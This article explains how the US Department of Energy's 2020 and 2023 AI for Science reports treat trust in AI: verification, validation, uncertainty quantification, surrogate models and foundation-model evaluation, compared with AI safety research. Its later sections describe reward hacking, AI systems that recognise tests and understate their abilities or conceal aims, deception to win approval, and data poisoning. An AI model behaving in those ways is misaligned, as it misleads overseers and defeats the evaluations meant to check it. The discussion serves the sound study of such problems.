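# Trustworthy and assured AI in the US Department of Energy's 2020 and 2023 AI for Science reports

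## What are the two reports, and why do they care about trust in AI?

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) funds a large share of the country's research in physics, chemistry and computing, and maintains its nuclear weapons. In 2020 and again in 2023, the DOE's national laboratories published a long report on what artificial intelligence (AI) could do for this work. Most of the pages describe opportunities, such as faster climate models, laboratories that plan and run their own experiments, and software that tunes particle accelerators. But according to both reports, people need a way to show when an AI system's output deserves trust before the system takes over a job in which an error could do grave harm, such as controlling a reactor.

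The department has 17 national laboratories with more than 50,000 staff, according to *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's press release on the 2023 report. Contractors run most of the laboratories for the government. The department's Office of Science funds basic research and large instruments, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside scientists can use. A different branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is responsible for the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear weapons stockpile. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do most of the weapons design. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes this division of labour.

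### From town halls to workshops

The first report, the Department of Energy's *AI for Science*, grew out of four open town halls held between July and October 2019. Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, three laboratories under the Office of Science, hosted them, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 scientists and engineers in attendance. Sixteen teams of specialists then wrote a chapter each, on subjects ranging from chemistry and fusion to software and computer chips. The report appeared in February 2020 (insideHPC, *Argonne Publishes AI for Science Report*, 2020). None of its chapters is about nuclear weapons, although one of the chapter leads was from Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

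The second report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, came out in May 2023. It draws on workshops that the laboratories held in 2022, this time with guidance from NNSA as well as the Office of Science, and the department's catalogue lists both as sponsors of the report. The three weapons laboratories joined the original three, and each of the six had a seat on the programme committee.

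NNSA's involvement added nuclear weapons work to the 2023 report, which has a chapter on the agency's needs and lists weapons design and stockpile maintenance among the expected benefits, alongside cosmology and batteries. This made trust in AI much more important, because chemists can discover a model's mistake by making the battery material it proposed, but nobody can check a nuclear weapon that way.

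The other change was the arrival of large language models. In 2019 the participants mostly pictured many small projects, with each group of scientists training a model on its own data. By 2022 companies had shown that one very large model, trained on broad data, could adapt to many tasks and sometimes picked up abilities its developers had not planned. The 2023 report calls such systems foundation models and argues that the department should build its own from scientific data. Contributors wrote the report as ChatGPT went from launch to 100 million users, and the text reflects this. The executive summary contains a passage on risks to society that has no counterpart in the 2020 summary, and the introduction warns about data poisoning, in which someone slips data into a training set to make the model behave wrongly.

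### What standing the reports have

Both reports record what a research community thought possible and wanted to do. They are not policy, and they don't oblige the department to act. The 2020 report states that it is not a detailed implementation plan. The 2023 report is bolder and calls itself a blueprint, but it is still a proposal from the laboratories to the people who control the budget.

The 2023 report was also a proposal from the laboratories that would receive the funding. They asked for a set of campaigns, each with hundreds of participants, on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project. That project employed more than 1,000 people to prepare software and hardware for the first American computers able to do a billion billion calculations a second. The executive summary also discusses at length how China, Japan and Europe are catching up, an argument laboratories usually make when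 they seek this kind of funding.

A somewhat more independent group, a subcommittee of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020), had already recommended a ten-year AI initiative in September 2020, with funding to match the exascale effort. The subcommittee, working at the request of the director of the Office of Science, also wrote that AI methods for science need provable correctness and quantified uncertainty. Its independence was limited, since its first meeting included a session with the organisers of the town halls.

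This self-interest should count against some of the reports' claims more than others. A laboratory gains by pointing to unsolved problems because it hopes to be paid to work on them, so the claim that trustworthy AI needs a programme of exascale size deserves some suspicion. There is much less reason to doubt that it is hard to know when to believe a computer model, because the weapons laboratories had faced that difficulty for more than 25 years before the first town hall.

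### Weapons that nobody explodes

The United States carried out its last nuclear test, called Divider, under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history. It had conducted 1,054 tests since 1945, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and has kept to a voluntary moratorium since Divider. President Trump announced in autumn 2025 that testing would resume. But in May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said explosive tests were unnecessary, though the president could still order one, as ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) reported. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office described the moratorium as still in force.

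The weapons still get older, and every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command must send the president and Congress an assessment of whether the weapons are safe and would work. At Sandia, three independent teams make their own assessments to catch anything the main group has missed, according to Sandia Lab News (2025).

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the first of these letters, in the mid-1990s, was only a few pages long and relied on the experience of staff who had recently tested weapons. Because that experience would be lost as people retired, the laboratories replaced it with a combination of inspection, old test records, smaller experiments and supercomputer simulation. In a "subcritical" experiment, for example, scientists compress plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.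 The results don't directly show that a weapon works, so scientists use them to check their computer codes, then rely on the codes for conditions that nobody has been able to observe since 1992.

A director who signs such a letter needs to know how wrong the code's results could be. The laboratories developed their discipline of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to meet this need, and their scientists brought that background to AI.

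### Verification, validation and uncertainty, with a bowling ball

The standard account of the three terms is the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), which explains them by way of a bowling ball. Suppose engineers want to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. They have a model. If air resistance is negligible, a ball dropped from height *h* lands after

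*t* = √(2*h*/*g*)

seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Pretend that nobody knows *g*, except that it lies somewhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The fall from 100 metres could then take anything from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds.

**Verification** checks that the computer program solves this equation correctly, without comparing the result to a real ball. This is easy for the falling ball because anyone can work out the right answer by hand. A weapons code usually has no exact answer to compare with, so programmers test it on simpler problems whose solutions they know. They cannot prove that the code has no errors, however many of these tests it passes.

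**Validation** means checking the model against the world for a particular use. In the Council's example, the engineers drop the ball from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, time each fall with a typical error of a tenth of a second, and use the results to narrow down *g*. Then they predict the fall from 60 metres, which they kept out of the fitting, and measure it. The prediction holds up, but whether it is good enough depends on the purpose. Nobody can declare a model valid in general, because it can suit one use and fail another.

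**Uncertainty quantification** (UQ) attempts to estimate how wrong a prediction may be and to trace that uncertainty to its sources. If the true value of *g* is 9.8, five drops with that timing error let us estimate it to within about 0.7, at 95 per cent confidence. Using that range in the equation gives a time of about 4.5 seconds, give or take 0.16, for a fall from 100 metres.

The 0.16 uncertainty is too small because it covers stopwatch errors but not the possibility that the model is wrong above 60 metres, where there are no measurements. Air resistance grows with speed. At these heights it barely affects a bowling ball, but it would affect a basketball, and the equation would give the same answer with the same uncertainty for both. The National Research Council committee conceded that even in this simple case there is no formal way to say how much confidence the 100-metre prediction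 deserves. Real problems have dozens or hundreds of inputs, so almost every new case falls outside the range of past measurements on at least one of them.

A single probability can also mislead because it doesn't show whether failures would happen independently or together, which the committee illustrated with weapons. If each weapon has a 10 per cent chance of failing because of sloppy manufacturing, the failures are independent and roughly nine in ten weapons will work. If instead there is a 10 per cent chance that the science behind the design is mistaken, either every weapon works or none does. The chance that any one weapon fails is the same in both cases, but only in the second is there a real chance of having no deterrent at all. A mistake in a shared computer model creates the same risk of every weapon failing together.

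### Surrogate models

UQ takes a lot of computing. The direct method is to run the model many times with different inputs to see how much the answers vary. This takes almost no computing for a falling ball, but a single run of a serious physics code can occupy a supercomputer, and buying a bigger machine does not help much. According to the 2023 report, making a three-dimensional simulation ten times finer takes a computer ten thousand times as powerful.

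A **surrogate model** is a way round this. If the equation for the ball took a day to solve, the engineers could solve it for a few hundred combinations of height and gravity, train a neural network on the results, and then use the network to get immediate estimates for other combinations. Because the network learns only from the simulation, it inherits the simulation's errors and adds its own. It will also produce a number for a height far outside its training examples, even though that number may be unreliable.

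The 2023 report describes a surrogate for a fusion-plasma code that runs more than 5,000 times faster than the original, and cosmology surrogates that compute certain statistics more than a billion times faster. Its contributors hoped for a speedup of at least a thousand times in climate modeling, which would let scientists run enough simulations to finally measure the uncertainty in their forecasts. Quantifying uncertainty is therefore one of the best reasons to use a surrogate, but nobody should rely on the results until the surrogate's own uncertainty has been quantified.

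Trust matters in controlling equipment as well as in simulation. The 2020 report predicts that AI will run equipment, and some of the department's instruments need a response within about 100 nanoseconds. That is far too fast for a person to approve each decision, so people have to do any checking beforehand. For AI control of critical services, the report treats "verifiable trust" as equal in importance to the capabilities themselves.

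In 2020 the laboratories knew that methods for establishing trust in AI barely existed. A year earlier, Nathan Baker of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and colleagues had reported on a 2018 workshop in the Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (2019). They set out six research directions, including robustness and interpretability, and described protocols for verification and validation in machine learning as "in their infancy". They also thought machine learning was unlikely ever to replace established physics-based models. By 2023 the laboratories expected AI to be used alongside traditional simulation at first, and to replace some applications entirely within several years. Physics codes, which in 2019 had seemed likely to remain available for checking AI results, might therefore not always be there.

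Foundation models pose a different problem for validation. The laboratories had validated each code for an intended use, such as simulating a particular weapon under particular conditions. A foundation model has no single intended use, and its appeal is that many teams can adapt it to tasks its builders never considered. The 2023 report says such models would need far more extensive testing than any simulation project had required.

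## What must be shown before a scientific AI model can be trusted?

The Department of Energy's 2020 report, *AI for Science*, names three "grand challenges" in the mathematics of AI in chapter 10. Two of them, building scientific knowledge into models and training them with less data and computing, concern performance. The other is to establish assurance, which the report defines as evidence that a model was built, trained and deployed in a way that suits its intended use.

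The Department of Energy's 2020 and 2023 AI for Science reports call for evidence that a model is valid, robust and reproducible, that its uncertainty has been quantified, and that its behaviour can be explained. They also raise the question of whether the training data contain enough information to teach the task without also teaching accidental patterns. Finally, they call for methods of proving whether a computer can learn a given problem at all from the available data.

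The AI for Science reports call for an explanation of why a particular model works for its problem, what it has learned to represent internally, and how its behaviour can be explained. They also call for an account of how confident its predictions are, given all the sources of uncertainty and the assumptions built into the model, and whether its errors can be meaningfully bounded.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and an engineer could likewise bound a model's errors without knowing why it works. The contributors didn't rank the questions or say what would count as a good enough answer, so a laboratory director who has to sign off on a model has no standard to judge it by.

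A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later filled some of this gap in *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025). It proposed that developers declare the pass mark in advance, for one task and one range of operating conditions. A model meant to control equipment would first run against a simulator, then on the real control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it receives live data but cannot act. Developers would have to qualify the model again after any later change to it, its data or its operating conditions.

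### Right for the right reason

Contributors to the 2020 report thought that validation should include asking whether a model makes the right decision for the right reason. A model can fail this test and still score very well. Such models are often compared to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners. *Clever Materials* (2026) tested whether models can succeed in a similar way on common materials-science datasets, and found that on some they can. For example, chemists work on different compounds in different periods and tend to publish their successes, so a model might learn which materials were popular, while learning very little chemistry.

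To see why more testing may not catch this, suppose a factory trains a model to find cracked welds in photographs. The night shift, which works under yellow lamps, took all the pictures of cracked welds, and the day shift took all the pictures of sound ones. The model could learn to recognise either cracks or yellow light, and both rules would give the same answer on every photograph. Holding back a fifth of the photographs for a test wouldn't reveal which rule it had learned, because the cracked welds in that fifth are yellow too. Adding more pictures taken the same way wouldn't help either. The test needs photographs on which the two rules disagree, such as sound welds under yellow lamps.

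This is why the contributors wrote that a single training dataset typically can't show whether a model has found a cause. They wanted AI to form a hypothesis, usually about what would happen if something were different, and then design an experiment to test it. One dataset could be enough if the lamps had varied at random, but few datasets are randomized in this way. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test data often share the accidental patterns of the training data, and models that rely on such patterns are common even in safety-critical medical tasks.

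The yellow-lamp experiment also rules out only the one shortcut that somebody thought to test. For control systems, the National Academies committee proposed testing against a suite of interventions, including operator actions, changed settings and equipment faults. That should catch more shortcuts, provided somebody can run the interventions or simulate them faithfully, though for a complete nuclear weapon the laboratories can only simulate them.

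### Estimating how wrong a prediction may be

The 2020 contributors expected established uncertainty quantification (UQ) methods to carry over wherever scientists use AI within physics-based applications. They were less hopeful about classifiers, because a change in the input too small to see can flip a classifier's answer. They also judged several approaches, including Bayesian neural networks, computationally intractable for many AI problems.

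The bowling ball from the National Research Council's account shows where the difficulty lies. The engineers had one unknown number, *g*, and kept a range of plausible values for it. A Bayesian neural network does the same for every one of its internal weights, *w*. To predict an output *y* from an input *x* after seeing data *D*, it averages over all the weights that the data leave plausible:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

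This integral is easy to compute with one unknown, but with a billion weights it has a billion dimensions, and nobody can compute it exactly. Approximations exist, but someone then has to check them.

An **ensemble** is a substitute that requires less computation. Researchers train perhaps ten networks on the same task, from different random starting points or on different portions of the data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In one example from the Department of Energy's 2023 report, Kipton Barros and Benjamin Nebgen at Los Alamos use an ensemble to learn the forces between atoms. Their system tests its own predictions to choose which computationally demanding simulations to run next.

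Disagreement among the networks can only expose errors that they don't share. Suppose the engineers train ten networks on bowling-ball drops, with height as the only input, and then use them to predict the fall of a basketball. All ten will give nearly the same wrong answer, because air resistance had no noticeable effect in their training data.

**Conformal prediction** comes with a mathematical guarantee. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

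1. Take a trained model *f* and 99 examples that it has never seen.
2. Measure the size of its error on each one, and line the errors up from smallest to largest.
3. For 90 per cent coverage, take the 90th error and call it *q*.
4. Report each new prediction as the range from *f*(*x*) − *q* to *f*(*x*) + *q*. This range is *C*(*x*).

If the next case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the line. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than *q*. In general, for a tolerated failure rate α and *n* examples, *q* is the error in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

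P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide. But it requires that the new case be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that nobody could tell from the statistics which case was the new one. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), violations of this condition are common. Out-of-distribution inputs violate it almost by definition, and they are also the inputs for which a user most needs a warning.

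*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Four of the five met a 90 per cent coverage target on patients from the original dataset. On a different group of patients, coverage for all five fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

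Good coverage before deployment does not guarantee good coverage afterwards. In the COVID-19 case study *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage clustered near the 90 per cent target on validation data but ranged from 12 to 100 per cent at test time. The cause is mathematical and not specific to medicine, so a surrogate for a physics code could fail in the same way.

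Even when the inputs don't change, conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average over all cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it doesn't hold for individual subsets of classes, so a change in how common each diagnosis is can break it. The paper recommends collecting new calibration data in each new setting. This is sensible for a hospital, but the weapons laboratories can't collect new data from nuclear explosions.

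Some methods recover part of the lost coverage without labelled data from the new setting. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, did so on standard image collections, but the prediction sets were larger, and sets large enough to be safe can be too large to be useful.

### Do theorems limit what anyone can assure?

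Chapter 9 of the 2020 report makes the more sweeping argument that mathematics rules out some guarantees altogether. It cites several theorems, but most of them support weaker conclusions than the chapter draws.

The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the result is "harmless", and does nothing if the result is "virus", so the detector would be wrong either way.

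The Department of Energy's contributors concluded that machine learning can't solve the problem of detecting new viruses. This is true if solving it means never misjudging any possible program, but the theorem behind it still allows useful detectors, such as one that catches most new viruses with few false alarms or one that blocks everything it can't show to be safe. The theorem applies equally to software that people write by hand, so it doesn't identify any special weakness in machine learning. The contributors cited a similar result about judging whether code can withstand arbitrary hardware faults, which also allows a useful test that sometimes errs.

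The contributors also wrote that nobody can guarantee the performance of any machine learning solution to problems with an unbounded Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Roughly, these are problems where the family of possible models is flexible enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. The theory rules out only a guarantee given in advance that covers every possible source of data. An engineer can still test the finished model on 1,000 fresh cases and estimate its error rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, as long as the cases resemble those the model will be used on.

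According to the chapter, a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski "prevents a machine from generating explanations in some cases even if they exist". Tarski proved that a formal language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, though a richer language can define it for them. The chapter gives no argument for extending this result to explanations of a neural network.

It is hard to see what that argument would be. If an explanation is a formal proof, a machine that works through all possible proofs in order will eventually find any that exists, which is the opposite of what the chapter claims. If an explanation is an account of how a network reached its output, the whole calculation is finite and can be inspected. It may involve billions of steps and mean nothing to a scientist, but Tarski's theorem has no bearing on that difficulty.

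The contributors also cited *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (2019), in which Shai Ben-David and colleagues constructed a learning problem for which the standard axioms of mathematics don't determine whether a successful learner exists. The answer depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. The contributors were right that learnability can be undecidable, and the result counts against hopes for a universal test of whether a problem is learnable. But the construction relies on infinitely many possible inputs, recorded with infinite precision. Reactor sensors have finite precision, and the theorem gives no reason to think that learning from their data is undecidable.

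The chapter's practical advice is sound even without the theorems. It recommended using known properties of a physical system, such as the smoothness of its behaviour, to narrow the problem to one with provable solutions. It cited work on estimating a reactor's power level as a success.

### Evidence for the person who decides

The 2023 report placed more emphasis on the people who must act on a model's output. According to chapter 12, an AI system must come with suitable evidence "as judged by the decision-maker". Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have since addressed part of this problem in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, which discusses how to express a foundation model's uncertainty so that analysts trust the model to the right degree.

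The chapter's most useful warning is that a certificate of robustness without solid mathematics behind it creates false confidence, which is worse than having no certificate. With the kidney-disease models, for example, a doctor who saw "90 per cent coverage" on the label would have had less reason to double-check than a doctor who saw no label.

The contributors explained why learned models require evidence that physics models do not require. A model derived from physical laws can predict beyond the data used to check it because the laws constrain its predictions. A neural network has far fewer constraints, so its success on one dataset is weaker evidence that it will succeed on the next. The contributors wanted to establish each AI system's operating envelope, the conditions under which it stays reliable. They also wanted to know when several reliable models remain reliable in combination,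 and to check every step of building a model so that engineers could trace a bad result to the data, the choice of model or the training algorithm.

Progress on uncertainty quantification may not last, because a method developed for one network design may not work on its successor. As an example, the 2023 report describes Bayesian methods for attention, the central mechanism in large language models, as a nascent field. Its contributors hoped to have verification and validation for the whole model-building process within three to five years, between 2026 and 2028.

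### Falling back on the physics code

The weapons chapter of the 2023 report contains a concrete plan for using a surrogate that nobody fully trusts. It applies to large simulations assembled from many parts:

1. Find the part that takes the most computing, and train a surrogate to imitate it.
2. Each time the simulation calls that part, run a UQ check on whether the surrogate is trustworthy for this input.
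3. If the estimated uncertainty is acceptable, use the surrogate's answer.
4. If it isn't, run the original physics code.
5. Add the difficult case to the training data, and retrain the surrogate.

The contributors imagined repeating this for one part after another until most of the simulation ran on surrogates.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the plan could achieve. Suppose each call to the physics code takes 1,000 units of computing time, and the surrogate and its check together take 5. Of a million calls, 1 per cent are out of distribution. The check flags 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

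The physics code then runs 9,500 times for correctly flagged out-of-distribution calls and 9,900 times because of false alarms. An average call takes 5 + 19.4 = 24.4 units, so the simulation runs about 41 times faster than before. But 500 out-of-distribution calls go undetected.

A stricter check would catch more of them. If it flagged 99 per cent of the out-of-distribution calls and 5 per cent of the rest, it would miss only 100, but the speed-up would drop to about 16-fold. The quality of the check matters more here than the speed of the surrogate, because with the original check even an instantaneous surrogate would make the simulation only about 52 times faster.

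Retraining doesn't directly address the 500 bad answers that the check accepted, because the system learns only from cases the check flagged. Auditing would also have trouble finding them. If engineers ran the physics code on one in every thousand accepted calls, they would examine about 980 calls and find an average of half a bad answer. More often than not they would find none, and might conclude that there was no problem. Some of the 500 may do no harm, but each step of a simulation feeds the next, so a single bad answer can spread. The bad answers may also cluster in the same unfamiliar conditions.

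Bhatia, Patki and colleagues (2023) have already released software for this, *Autonomous MultiScale Library*, which connects physics simulations to surrogates, with uncertainty checks and stored data. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), its uses include modelling radiation transport and the explosive TATB, and it returns to the original simulation if the surrogate introduces uncontrollable errors. This fallback works only if the errors are detected.

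The cut-off for acceptable uncertainty is also hard to set. Tynes (2023), in *Controlling AI Surrogates for Costly Science Codes With Accuracy Guarantees*, pointed out that the best cut-off changes during a simulation and described a method that adjusts it along the way.

The plan works only while somebody maintains the physics code, because the laboratory needs it as a fallback and as a source of correct answers for retraining.

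### Evaluating foundation models

A language model usually answers a chemist's question without using physics code. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that foundation models have no equivalent of the verification, validation and uncertainty quantification methods for traditional simulation, and that those methods don't transfer directly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) recommends ways to adapt them for scientific machine learning more generally. Its recommendations start with defining the problem clearly and extend past the model's release.

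*EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), from Argonne, sets out a method for evaluating AI models as research assistants that combines four kinds of test. Multiple-choice questions cover factual knowledge, and open questions cover reasoning and coding. In "lab-style" experiments, an expert works through a real research problem with several models and grades each response. In "field-style" experiments, software analyses many ordinary conversations between scientists and a model.

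The tests gave very different impressions of what the models could do. GPT-4o correctly answered 87 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on climate science. But on 80 coding problems drawn from real research, leading models such as o1-preview solved only 7.7 per cent. When Argonne researchers brought their own problems to o1-preview in November 2024, 51 per cent compared it to a PhD student or postdoc, while 21 per cent thought its solutions notably novel. These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The gap between recalling facts and doing research matters more than the scores, because a laboratory that relied on the multiple-choice result would have badly overestimated what its assistant could do.

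Grading was also a problem, as several reviewers of the same multiple-choice question agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether it was good enough to use. The lab-style experiments gave much more detail, but took two researchers five or six hours to compare models on a specific task.

Cappello and colleagues also tried to measure uncertainty without access to a model's weights, which companies don't usually let customers inspect. Chemists can write the same molecule as several different strings of text. The Argonne team gave GPT-4 alternative strings for one molecule, asked each question repeatedly, and measured how much the answers varied. They then scored how well this variation separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.86 to 0.99 for predicting chemical reactions, a task at which the models did poorly, but only 0.55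 to 0.77 for predicting molecular properties. Like an ensemble, the method can't detect a mistake that is the same every time, because it treats consistent answers as certain.

Tests like these can help a scientist decide whether an assistant is worth using when the scientist will check its work, but they don't establish the bound on errors that the 2020 contributors wanted for high-consequence applications. The National Academies committee similarly considered foundation models suitable now for exploratory science, surrogate modelling and advice, but recommended against using them for control, protection and licensing until the department has standards for assuring them. It also expected AI to increase the need for physical experiments, because simulation alone can't guarantee correct predictions in high-stakes uses.

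## How do the reports' aims compare with AI safety research, and what has the department done since?

AI safety researchers were working on several of the laboratories' problems before the first town hall. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) studied accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, so they used an office-cleaning robot as their example. Habits the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, for the same reason that a surrogate model can give bad answers outside its training data.

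Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out a wider agenda in four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning against outside hazards such as cyberattacks. Under monitoring, they asked for calibrated models. When a calibrated model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. They also expected organisations running powerful AI to need the caution of a nuclear power plant. The Department of Energy's 2023 report cites this paper in chapter 12, which calls for new ways to explain models and communicate their reliability.

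The two fields also share a vocabulary, which both took from systems engineering. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, held in Singapore in April 2025. Its glossary sums up verification as "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?", definitions that an engineer at a weapons laboratory would accept.

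| Area | Department of Energy reports | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Noisy data, rare events and deliberate attacks | The same hazards, including attacks nobody specified in advance (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty | Error bounds and a known operating envelope | Calibrated confidence, above all on unfamiliar inputs (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| Interpretability | Explanations in terms of the scientific subject | Searches for hidden functions and unexpected abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
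| Formal verification | Formal methods for checking algorithms | Guarantees that a system meets its specification (*The Singapore Consensus*) |

The aims in the interpretability row seem to differ. A plasma physicist wants to look inside a model to learn about plasma or to check that the model has learned real physics. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to find things in a model that somebody had hidden or that nobody had intended.

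### Accurate predictions, wrong objective

Alignment research starts from the possibility that a system does exactly what its training encouraged and still causes harm. In reinforcement learning, developers give a system a numerical reward for results they like, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. As an example of what researchers call reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

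The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as a daily practical problem. In one example, a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

A test of accuracy would miss this. Suppose each training session lasts an hour, the drone earns one point for every minute of coverage, and a trip to recharge takes ten minutes. A drone that recharges once earns 50 points. A drone that never recharges earns 60, then crashes just after the session ends. Training favours the second drone, but the operators much prefer the first because they would count a lost drone as minus 1,000. The fault lies in what the developers rewarded, so the second drone may still pass the accuracy test by forecasting its battery level perfectly.

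The developers could add a penalty for crashing, but the designer of a cleaning robot would also have to think of vases, sockets, walls and everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the environment, based on the distance *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀) between its present state and its starting state. A robot trained this way would also try to stop anyone else from changing the environment. A better penalty would compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is unsafe when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

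In its discussion of reinforcement learning, the Department of Energy's 2020 AI for Science report warns that shaping rewards for control systems could make training inefficient and costly. The discussion also raises concerns about narrow applicability and poor robustness, but not the possibility that training might succeed and teach the wrong behaviour.

The Department of Energy's 2023 report comes closer to AI safety research than the 2020 report does. Chapter 12 describes learning with "poorly defined objective functions" as a critical challenge, especially for automated laboratories, where it is hard to write down what counts as a good discovery. The chapter aims for methods, within three to five years, that turn people's descriptions of what they know and need into cost functions and other parts of a model. This overlaps with what alignment researchers call the specification problem.

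Their worst case was still a mistaken belief. They feared that a system with an outdated picture of the world would be "highly confident but wrong" and might then make catastrophic decisions. For example, an AI controller might cut off a hospital's electricity because it misjudged demand, and better data would help prevent that. But if it cut off the hospital because its reward counted only the average supply across a city, better data might lead it to cut off more hospitals.

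The contributors proposed physical limits on what a self-guided system may do. This is a good idea partly because a limit can block a dangerous action whatever its cause, but whoever sets the limits has to consider the hospital.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The validation methods in the two reports rely on a model behaving in use as it did in testing when the inputs are similar. Hendrycks and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this for more capable systems. Volkswagen built cars that defeated emissions monitors, and in one experiment, simple digital organisms evolved to "play dead" while monitored and behaved differently afterwards. A system trained to win human approval may deceive the people who give it, without any malice, because deception can earn more approval.

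This has since become a practical problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), behaviour that undermines human control is now a major challenge for safety testing. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and might therefore understate its abilities or conceal its aims. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so people may struggle to check the oversight itself. The document is a companion to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence.

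More test cases don't solve this if the model can recognise each one as a test. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, because its guarantee fails once a model can distinguish real use from a test.

The 2023 report proposes that self-guided AI systems provide "self-certified notions of trust". This is reasonable for a surrogate model that has the physics code as a fallback. But it looks risky if developers reward a system for appearing trustworthy, because the system can learn to certify itself without being trustworthy.

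The omission matters more for some kinds of AI than for others. A surrogate for a fusion code takes in numbers and returns numbers. It doesn't choose actions, and there is little reason to fear that it will deceive anyone. Much of what the laboratories planned in 2020 was of this kind, so the old questions about error and fitness for use were mostly the right ones. By 2023, the contributors also imagined an electricity grid with millions of autonomous AI actors, and laboratories that run their own experiments. People need to know what such systems will do with the access they have.

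The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report that lists ten principles for AI agents. Several of them don't depend on correctly identifying a system's aims. Under least privilege, for example, an agent gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that schedules X-ray experiments couldn't change the safety interlocks, whatever led it to try. Another principle, interruptibility, means that people can stop an agent partway through a task.

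### Proof instead of testing

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft and nuclear power plants, and should meet standards at least as strict. They doubted that experiments alone could show that a system meets such standards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release.

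Even honest tests need a lot of data. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that if a driverless car travels a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, so the evidence supports little more than "probably". Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only while conditions stayed the same, and other drivers might start to behave more aggressively around driverless cars.

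Their alternative has three parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

A water tank makes a simple example. An AI controller raises or lowers the level *h* by an amount *a* each minute, and leaks and inflows change it by a further *w*, which is never more than 1 centimetre in either direction. The world model is

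*h*ₙₑₓₜ = *h* + *a* + *w*

and the specification is that *h* must never exceed 100 centimetres. Engineers add a filter that permits an action only if *h* + *a* + 1 ≤ 100. The controller always has at least one permitted action, which is to lower the level by 1 centimetre. If the level starts at or below 100, it therefore stays there for ever. The proof says nothing about how the controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands, trained on a badly designed reward.

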